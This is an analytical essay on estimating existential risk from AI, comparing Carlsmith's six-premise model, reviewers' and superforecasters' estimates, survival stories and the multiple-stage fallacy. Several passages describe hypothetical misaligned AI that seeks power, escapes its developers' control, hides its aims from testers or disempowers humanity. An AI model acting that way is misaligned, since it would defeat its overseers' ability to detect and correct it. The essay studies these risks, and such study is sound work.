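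Deliberate misuse removes the second link even when the AI does plan. Grey and Segerie point out that the AI may work exactly as designed, with the harm coming from the person using it. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes a pathway in which a developer releases a tool that helps design biological agents, and someone uses it to design, produce and release one. Developers can intervene early in this pathway by limiting what the tool can do, and governments can intervene later by preparing for pandemics. Better alignment might help if it made the AI refuse such requests, but not if it only made the AI obey its user.

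For comparison, Chin cites the anthrax letters that killed five people in the US in 2001. The attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and dry the spores. The worry is that AI could allow someone with less skill to do the same or worse. But an attack like that falls very far short of ending humanity's prospects, and AI would have to help make up the whole difference. A human group that used AI to seize power would face a different problem in making its rule permanent. Rulers die, quarrel and lose the loyalty of their followers, so the group would need AI that kept it in power despite all of that.

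The four main routes remove different links:

| Route | Superintelligence | Misaligned objectives | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated harms | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if civilisation collapses for good |
| Gradual disempowerment | Something close to it | Not needed | Needed, but people hand control over |
| People supply the plans | Not needed | Not needed | Most people lose control to a few others |
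| Deliberate misuse | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if the attack causes extinction or permanent collapse |

### Splitting the total in two

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep such routes in the calculation. Let E be an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. Let C be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which people might or might not recover from. Then:

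P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The first part equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened.

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and the chance Q of avoiding all the existential outcomes after it is 80%. The chance of a catastrophe followed by an existential outcome is then 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of reaching an existential outcome without a catastrophe, the total is 5%. Better preparation for disasters that raised Q to 90% would halve the 2% but reduce the total only to 4%. These figures are invented, since Sienicki and Sienicki give none.

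The perfect storm belongs to the first part, the risk from great disasters, and gradual disempowerment usually belongs to the second. A takeover by a superintelligence could belong to either, because it might kill billions of people or happen without any violence. Anyone who estimates only the first part is implicitly setting the second to zero, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who does this should say so.

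They reject assessing every kind of AI risk with a single formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because the importance of each factor depends on the route to catastrophe. For example, a system with scores of 0.9 for capability, 0.05 for autonomy and 0.8 for access would get 0.036 overall. That low score might be reassuring if the AI were acting alone, but it would be badly misleading if a skilled terrorist were directing it.

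The split gives us two parts to add up, but we still have to estimate the size of each. Although the parts can't overlap, their causes can affect each other. Heavy dependence on AI could make a catastrophe harder to stop, and a catastrophe could push governments to hand over more decisions to AI. A forecaster who estimated the parts separately could easily miss these effects.

### Time to correct course

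The obvious objection is that a slow process gives people time to notice and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

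His criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, though she says little about what would cause them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that losses in one area weaken the defences in the others. For example, voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. The example of the machine-breakers also only partly supports Jedlička, who concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

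Having time also helps only if people can see what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise until late in the process of automation, then collapse before it is complete. Christiano argues that people who are good at catching small failures may never experience a medium-sized one that would alarm them. A slow build-up can also end in a fast crisis. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Chin uses as an analogy, trading algorithms that had spread over several years helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. But prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is not evidence that such damage is permanent.

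Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the US does, and China's government tightly controls its deployment, so he expects different societies to follow different paths. In *What failure looks like*, countries that slow down soon fall behind economically and militarily, which could be a powerful reason not to slow down. But many countries today have much smaller economies and weaker armies than the leading powers and still govern themselves, so falling behind doesn't have to mean losing control.

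Sienicki and Sienicki hold that calling a loss of control permanent requires separate evidence. Delegating decisions to machines doesn't show that people could never take them back, and neither does failing to take them back by a particular date. Christiano gave an argument for permanence in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers together are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to reverse the change.

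Kulveit and colleagues make the related argument that past regimes and ideologies eventually collapsed if they failed people badly enough, but a society that ran on machines could fail them indefinitely.

This is the best reason to expect permanence, but it applies only once machines can mine, build, repair and defend everything they depend on. Until then, people can still correct course, because workers can halt the system by refusing to maintain power stations. Neither argument shows that people would fail to correct course in that time.

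## Whether splitting the risk into steps distorts the estimate

Soares's overall estimate fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six, and he blamed the multiple-stage fallacy. If he is right, some of the low estimates in this debate are low partly because of how people calculated them.

### Three ways a chain can mislead

Yudkowsky named the fallacy about ten years ago. As Harms quotes him, it has three components: people don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened, overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities.

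To see how the first error works, suppose a catastrophe needs six steps and a forecaster doesn't know how competent the people in charge of AI will be. If they are incompetent, each step has a 95% chance of happening. If they are competent, each has a 55% chance. The forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the first step has a 75% chance. Using 75% for the other five steps as well gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. But if the first five steps happen, there is a 94% chance that the people in charge are incompetent, which raises the chance of the sixth step to about 93%. The correct chance of catastrophe is 38%, more than twice as high.

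Assuming that the earlier steps happened doesn't always make the later ones more likely, though. Trillion-dollar damage from AI would be evidence that institutions are bad at handling AI, but the damage might also frighten governments into acting. A forecaster who ignored the second effect would overestimate the probability of disempowerment.

The second error is to treat the probability of one route as the probability of the outcome. Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six of his premises are true. He argues that the last three hold in nearly any scenario where power-seeking AI ruins humanity's prospects, so the omitted scenarios are mostly ones where the incentives or alignment difficulty premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity although nobody had a strong incentive to. He doubts that the omitted scenarios make up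 more than half of the total risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10%.

The third error comes from caution about giving high probabilities, and it can occur even when the forecaster isn't mistaken about the world. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the total is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A forecaster who is uneasy about going that high might give each step 75%, which doesn't look unreasonable for any single step but lowers the total to 0.75⁶, or 18%.

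Adding trivial steps distorts the estimate further. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter says a creative person could add dozens of conditions such as "and false vacuum decay hasn't happened yet", referring to a hypothetical physical event that would destroy the world. Someone unwilling to give any of these conditions more than 99% would lower the total by about a tenth after adding ten of them. The commenter notes that leaving a condition out amounts to giving it 100%, so giving it a very high probability shouldn't be more controversial than omitting it.

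### Why people still multiply

The chain rule is exact, so multiplying isn't itself a fallacy. The errors come from the numbers people put in or from how they interpret the result. Bentham's Bulldog, who uses a chain himself, says people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

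A single overall estimate can imply something the forecaster would reject if they noticed it. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence this century at 40% and, on reflection, thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence by then. Together, these estimates imply an 80% chance of catastrophe if someone does. If that figure surprises the forecaster, they should change at least one of the other two. In cases like this, Carlsmith is right to answer the charge of bias by saying that a single forecast can hide how much has to happen.

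In the LessWrong discussion, he nevertheless says he is sympathetic to the possibility that having so many premises biased some estimates downwards, and that he is thinking about how to address it. His three-premise version gave nearly the same total, but this does little to rule out the bias because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

A low total is also a confident claim. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an EA Forum discussion of Carlsmith's report, objects that putting the risk at 5% requires being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. The commenter thinks that is "an awful lot of confidence", even if Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the premises. Someone who avoids extreme probabilities at every step can therefore reach an extreme total. The total may still be right,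 since most specific disasters are unlikely, but a forecaster who chose moderate probabilities only out of modesty should notice that the result is extreme.

The problem is most serious for very small totals. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an outcome assuming the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. The paper tests this idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

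Thorstad's figure of one in five million is open to this objection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is seriously flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 2,500 times his total. The same 1% chance of a flaw could add at most about one percentage point to Carlsmith's 5%. So the objection gives Thorstad a strong reason to raise his number, but not to raise it close to Soares's.

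### The reverse error

Moderate numbers can also make a total too high. Suppose a writer lists ten independent ways in which AI could end civilisation, and the true chance of each is 1%. The chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. A reader who finds the stories vivid and gives each one 5% gets 40%, although the error on each is only four percentage points. Adding the ten figures instead gives 50%, because the sum double-counts worlds where two of the disasters would happen.

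People seldom do this calculation openly. More often they say that there are so many ways for things to go wrong that one of them surely will, without estimating how likely each one is.

Splitting survival into stages can have the same effect. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Knowing little about any particular year, this person gives each one a 99% chance of survival, which puts the total risk of AI killing everyone at 63%. Harms uses the example to warn against relying on a vague "outside view" for each step, which he accuses Bentham's Bulldog of doing. Soares's proposal to start from the conditions that survival requires is vulnerable too, since three moderate probabilities gave survival only a 22.5% chance.

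If we assign likely conditions probabilities that are too low, we underestimate the probability of the outcome that requires all of them. That outcome might be catastrophe or survival, so we can't infer the direction of the bias just from the number of steps.

### One project and thirty

Some of the dispute about whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive comes from counting different things. Several conditions must all hold for a single AI project to destroy humanity's prospects. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its system plans well enough to recognize that power is useful, a 20% chance that the system's goals are then misaligned, a 40% chance that it then escapes its developers' control, and a 50% chance that it can then defeat everyone else. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that the project causes a catastrophe in this way.

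Humanity has to survive every superintelligence project. If there are 30 of them, each with an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. A developer could therefore be right that its own project was 98% safe even though the total risk was close to 50%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that projects fail independently. Projects share training methods, staff and published research, so the same hidden problem may affect many of them. If the 30 systems were so alike that either all of them failed or none did, the total risk would be 2%. In an intermediate case, there might be a 90% chance that alignment is easy and no project fails, and a 10% chance that it is hard and each project has a 20% risk. Each project would still have a 2% risk overall, but the total would be about 10%, because catastrophe is almost certain after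 30 attempts if alignment is hard.

Correlation lowers the total in these examples because it makes the projects more likely to fail together. It doesn't make any single project safer, and a developer whose system resembles a rival's can't count on the rival's system to stop its own. The risk per project may also change. Carlsmith expects that, unless someone actively prevents it, more and more groups will become able to build these systems, and some of them will be less cautious.

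We can't multiply Carlsmith's 5% by a number of projects, because his premises are about all the relevant systems deployed by 2070, and the 5% is already meant to cover them together. But a forecaster who pictured only one company and one launch, as Lifland worries some do, has estimated the risk from a single launch, like the 2%, when asked for the combined risk, like the 45%.

### Counting ways to survive

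*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) focuses on how humanity could survive AI rather than on how AI could cause a catastrophe. It starts with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to deny one of the premises. The paper examines four "survival stories", each a specific way in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI.

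In the first two scenarios, AI never becomes extremely powerful. Scientific barriers may stop it (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, extremely powerful systems exist but don't destroy humanity. With alignment, the systems' goals prevent them from doing so. With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

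To get a probability of catastrophe, a forecaster estimates the chance that the first story fails, then the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on, and multiplies the four numbers. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%.

Modesty can lower this total as it lowers totals like Carlsmith's, because catastrophe still requires every item on the list to go the wrong way. A fifth story with an even chance of success would halve the 6% to 3%. Any one story is enough for survival here, whereas Soares's calculation requires all of his conditions. The approach's main advantage is that it makes optimists explain what they expect to save us. Someone relying on a ban, for instance, must explain how it would become global. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to their critics, doubt that unrest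 over lost jobs would lead to a global ban, because a European ban might not change policy in the US or China.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. Many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, might keep one another in check, much as Aschenbrenner expects rival AIs to do. Humanity would then survive even though people weren't overseeing the systems in any normal sense and the systems' goals weren't safe. A forecaster who overlooked this possibility would overestimate the probability of catastrophe.

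Adding a fifth story called "everything else" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. Dung therefore treats the risk left over by the survival stories as an upper bound. A chain like Carlsmith's can miss routes to catastrophe, so he treats its total as a lower bound and recommends using both. If someone's chains of destruction add up to 20% but their survival stories leave only a 10% risk, at least one of the two calculations must be wrong.

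Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they are willing to add rival AIs as a fifth story. But they don't think the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. Your friend might stay away for some other reason, but you know enough about why people skip parties for the estimate to be fairly reliable.

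The party comparison makes Cappelen and colleagues' method sound more reliable than it is, because people have plenty of experience with skipping parties and none with living alongside superintelligence. Their discussion of rival AIs also shows how hard it is to judge how much weight a new story deserves. In a simple model, if 30% of the AIs are aligned and all the AIs bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about 30% of the resources. A cautious person would prefer that to a 30% chance of having everything. But the AIs might fight, and the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill us or be more capable because their designers made no trade-offs for safety. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to judge whether one superintelligence or many would be safer.

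Dung's lower bound also holds only if the numbers in the chain aren't too high, and the upper bound only if the numbers in the survival stories aren't too low. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the US and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI before anyone built a powerful system. Their method would count that future as a plateau, and therefore as survival, even if the war ended civilisation. Their estimate is even harder to compare with Carlsmith's because they consider failures of alignment over thousands of years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070.

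### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Bentham's Bulldog reached his estimate of 2.6% with what is in effect a list of five survival stories. Each gets a chance of working if the ones before it have failed:

| Way to survive | Chance that it works | Risk left if it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them safe enough goals | 70% | 27% |
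| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut the systems down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% estimate is the product 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, and it covers only misaligned AI. He gives about 8% to other ways in which AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so he puts the total risk higher than 2.6%.

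Harms thinks this argument makes all three of Yudkowsky's errors. He thinks the clearest case of poor updating is between the second and third stages. The third stage applies only if reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the system's training, has failed to make the AI safe. But one reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for hope at that stage is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. Harms objects that this counts the same reason twice.

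Harms also asks why the second and third stages are separate. Together they give alignment a 91% chance of success if someone builds the systems, since both attempts fail only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. A reader may find 70% reasonable for each stage but think 91% is too high for the pair. One commenter thought Bentham's Bulldog was using "human feedback" as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods, and Harms concedes that, if so, much of his criticism of the second stage may fail. But that reading would strengthen his complaint about double counting, because fewer methods would be left for the third stage.

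He calls the 60% chance of success that Bentham's Bulldog gives the fourth stage "insanely overconfident", because the AI has to do something scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had himself pointed out that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Using 33% for this stage raises his estimate of the total risk from 2.6% to 4.4%.

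That is a fair way to expose an optimistic guess, but Harms is using the method he criticises. The five requirements depend on each other, just as the steps to catastrophe do. A disaster frightening enough to unite governments would also make them more willing to fight hard and keep a ban in place. If the first requirement has an 80% chance of being met, the later ones might be more likely than that once it is met, and the chance of stopping the AI could be well above 33%.

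Bentham's Bulldog denies committing the fallacy. He says he explicitly assumes that the earlier stages have failed, and that even then everyone's death isn't guaranteed. He contrasts his argument with Nate Silver's staged argument about Donald Trump's chances as a candidate. If Trump got through the first three stages, he would very likely get through the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that escaped early notice might still be unable to defeat humanity. So he thinks the number of controversial steps is a legitimate reason for scepticism.

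He is right that conditioning is possible, but saying that he has done it doesn't show that he has done it enough. If ordinary training fails because nobody can control what goals an AI acquires, more sophisticated methods may fail for the same reason. If it fails because companies are careless, they may also ignore a near miss. Lowering the third stage from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 40% brings the total to 7.8%, three times the original figure. He might have good reasons for keeping the higher numbers, but they would have to still hold after ordinary training had failed.

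Harms recommends two stages instead. We might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a warning shot leads to a ban, or we might build it and be fine. This would separate optimism about politics from optimism about the technology. On Bentham's Bulldog's numbers, the risk if someone builds superintelligence and nobody then shuts it down is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. He therefore differs from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly because he trusts in a shutdown, which Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome. But 7.2% is still far from near-certainty, and most of the remaining difference is a disagreement about alignment.

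### Multiplied totals and direct guesses

We can look for distortion by comparing the product of a person's step estimates with their direct estimate of the total risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave its six premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In the LessWrong discussion of the reviews, he says his overall estimate is higher partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

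Garfinkel noticed a similar gap in the same discussion. His premises gave 0.4%, which surprised him a little because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the long chain might have biased the estimate downward somewhat, even if catastrophe does need many steps.

Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%, also about five times the product of their medians for the six premises, which is about 0.2%. In response to two differently worded questions, they gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Those figures multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline and looser definition could account for some of the increase.

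All of these gaps are in the direction expected from Yudkowsky's argument, and quite small changes at each step could produce them. For example, an average of 87% per premise gives Kokotajlo's 44%, and an average of 93% gives his 65%. For the superforecasters, the corresponding averages are 36% and 46%.

But when a direct guess differs from the step-by-step estimate, the direct guess may be the less accurate one. Kokotajlo already believed in the fallacy and raised his total because of it, so his 65% isn't independent evidence that the fallacy affected him. An overall estimate can also include catastrophes outside the six premises, in which case both of his numbers could be right. Garfinkel's surprise is better evidence of a bias, since he had no wish to reach a higher number, but it is still one person's recollection of what he would have guessed.

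The superforecasters' gap could appear even if each superforecaster were consistent, because the product of the group's medians may not equal the median of the individual products. Suppose three people each estimate two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives totals of 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. If the third person had instead given 90% to both premises, the median total would still be 9%, but the medians would multiply to 81%.

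Most of Carlsmith's other reviewers gave overall estimates that match the product of their premise probabilities, which doesn't help show whether the steps distort the estimate. They may have found the product convincing or simply reported it. Good Judgment rightly asked the superforecasters whether their products differed from the totals they would have given directly, but someone who has just worked through six premises can no longer give a direct estimate unaffected by them. A better test would randomly assign some forecasters to estimate an outcome in stages and others to estimate it in one go, using questions that resolve within a year or two.

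Even a fivefold distortion would leave most of the disagreement in place. Correcting for it would raise an estimate like Carlsmith's from 5% to 25%, but it would raise Thorstad's total only to one in a million. Thorstad gives alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and Soares gives it 95%, and no way of dividing up the argument will reconcile those two numbers.

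## Which link changes the total most

Thorstad and Soares disagree most about how hard alignment is. Other forecasters differ mainly over timing, or over whether people could stop a misaligned system. Which link changes the total most therefore depends on both the arithmetic and whose estimates we compare.

### How far each link can move

In a product, every link has the same proportional effect. Halving any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities halves his 5.1% total, and it makes no difference which one. But some links have more room to move than others. No probability can exceed 100%, so a link that is already high can't add much:

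| Link | Carlsmith's estimate | Total if the link were certain | Total if the link were 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

Raising the probability of either alignment difficulty or disempowerment to 100% would multiply his total by 2.5. Raising the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe to 100% would multiply it by only 1.05. Lowering a link by ten percentage points also changes the total more when that link's probability is low, because ten points is then a larger share of it.

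If any link is close to zero, the risk from this route is too, whatever the other five are. But raising one link isn't enough to turn Carlsmith's 5% into a high total. Even if alignment difficulty and disempowerment were both certain, his total would be 32%, less than half of Soares's.

These calculations change one or two links and hold the others fixed, but a single discovery can affect several. Suppose researchers found that AI systems could hide their aims from testers more easily than expected. Carlsmith might then raise alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 50% each, and high-impact failures from 65% to 75%. Together, these three ten-point increases would raise his total to 9.3%.

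Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% narrowed a bit when he drew each probability at random from a distribution, but he warned that random draws miss some of the correlations between premises.

### Where the reviewers differ

Carlsmith's reviewers included Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney, as well as the people whose objections have already come up. Most of them gave a probability for each link, assuming that the earlier ones held, and an overall estimate for 2070:

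| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% (last three links together) | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
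| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (May 2023 medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
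| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

One way to find the most disputed link is to divide the highest answer by the lowest. Thorstad's numbers are so low that they need separate treatment. Soares gave separate answers for too few links to include, and the second anonymous reviewer mostly gave limits, such as "over 80%", instead of exact figures. For the other reviewers, leaving out the superforecasters, the ratios are:

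| Link | Lowest | Highest | Ratio | Ratio without the single lowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3.6 |
| Incentives | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 80% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| High-impact failures | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 95% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 98% | 2 | 1.4 |

High-impact failures change the total most, but only because one anonymous reviewer gave them 10%. Feasibility's ratio of 9 depends on Wallace's answer. Without the lowest answer for each link, feasibility and disempowerment have the widest ranges, and the differences between links are much smaller. With so few reviewers, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order. The small ratio for incentives is more robust, since two people gave the lowest answer.

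Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at about 2%. But if they learned that the systems in question were certainly feasible by 2070, Wallace's other numbers would imply a 17% risk, while the anonymous reviewer's would imply only 2.5%. The anonymous reviewer is hopeful because people might prevent trillion-dollar failures, whereas Wallace assigns a 95% probability to the link in which those failures occur.

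Two totals can also differ widely without a large disagreement about any one link. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is about 107 times that of Garfinkel's, but their biggest difference is a factor of 5, on alignment difficulty. They differ by a factor of 3.2 on disempowerment, 2.6 on feasibility, 1.8 on high-impact failures, 1.3 on catastrophe and 1.1 on incentives.

Including Thorstad's estimate of 0.1% for alignment difficulty increases the ratio for that link from 5.3 to 800, and including his 0.5% for disempowerment increases that link's ratio from 4.8 to 190. Replacing his alignment difficulty estimate with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his total 400-fold, but only to about one in 11,000 (0.009%). Also replacing his disempowerment estimate with Carlsmith's 40% would raise it to 0.7%.

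Ratios can make differences between very small numbers look large, though. Lowering Carlsmith's alignment estimate from 40% to 1% would remove 5.0 of his 5.1 percentage points of risk. Lowering it further, to 0.1%, would divide the total by ten but remove only about 0.1 points. Someone who wants to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or to zero can mostly ignore the difference between alignment estimates of 1% and 0.1%.

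### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Disempowerment changes the total most. Replacing Carlsmith's estimate for it with the superforecasters' lower median would divide his total by 8, compared with 2.6 for high-impact failures and 2.4 for catastrophe. Together, these three replacements would divide the total by about 49. The superforecasters' medians for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty are higher than Carlsmith's, and using all three would double his total.

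The superforecasters' medians imply a 10.4% chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the 13.5% implied by Joe Carlsmith's numbers. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens after that. If the superforecasters adopted his 40% chance that such damage leads to humanity's disempowerment, the product of their medians would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%.

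A median can hide a lot of disagreement. When 21 superforecasters answered in September 2022, before any group discussion, seven gave disempowerment 1% or less, while the others ranged from 4% to 70%. On whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, nine gave at least 95% and eight gave 20% or less, so a median near the middle describes few of them. They may have been disagreeing about what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this link largely a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

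The group then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and other superforecasters added their views. By May 2023 the median for disempowerment had fallen from 13.5% to 5%, and the median for catastrophe from 76.5% to 40%. The product of the six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, but the median for the overall risk rose from 0.3% to 1%. These two figures would have moved together for one forecaster whose total always equalled the product of the links, but the medians of a changing group can move in opposite directions. The factor of 8 is therefore a good but imprecise indication of where the group differs from Carlsmith.

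### A simulation based on 42 people's answers

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the EA Forum as Froolow, tried to account for such differences between people. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates surveyed 42 people from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

The survey assumed that somebody had invented artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It therefore left out feasibility. It added a link to exclude cases where people deliberately tell the AI to do something catastrophic, and it set no deadline of 2070. The averages were:

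| Link, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
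| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The disempowerment link explains a little over half of the difference between the experts' total and the full group's. Replacing the group's 57.0% for this link with the experts' 75.9% raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with 29.6% for the experts. The experts' higher numbers for most other links explain the rest. Bates, who calls the link "containment" because it fails if people can contain the AI, overstates its effect in thinking it explains almost all of the difference.

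The 18.7% figure does not account for uncertainty in the averages. To include it, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each link, so the incentives figure might come from one person and the containment figure from another. It then multiplies the six answers. Bates ran this 5,000 times and treated each product as the risk in a world we might be living in.

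The risk was below 3% in about half of these simulated worlds and at least 50% in about 5% of them. Bates summarised all 5,000 results with a single figure of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original 18.7%.

The study explains the drop by noting that when the links are multiplied, one high answer can't make up for a very low one. Six links at 60% give a total of 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the total falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

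This is correct, and it explains why so many of the simulated worlds are fairly safe, but not why the overall estimate should fall to 1.6%.

### Why 18.7% became 1.6%

Uncertainty about independent links doesn't lower the average risk. If X and Y are independent, then:

average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y)

Suppose there are two links, and each is independently equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as the product of the two links' 50% averages. The true total is probably below 10%, since three of the four are, but the overall chance of catastrophe is still 25% because of the 81% case.

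The same is true of the survey data. The simple mean of the 5,000 products is 9.65%. Multiplying the simple means of the individual links gives 9.74%, and Bates attributes the small difference to missing answers. So if we use simple means throughout, allowing for uncertainty changes almost nothing.

The 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To combine n forecasts, we multiply their odds, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability. For example, forecasts of 1% and 50% have odds of 1/99 and 1, so this method gives 9%, compared with a simple mean of 25.5%.

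This average gives great weight to forecasts close to 0% or 100%, and the result depends on whether it is taken before or after multiplying the links. Bates did it both ways. Averaging each link first and then multiplying gave 18.7%, because answers such as 99% pulled several links up. Multiplying first and then averaging the products gave 1.6%, because very small products pulled the result down.

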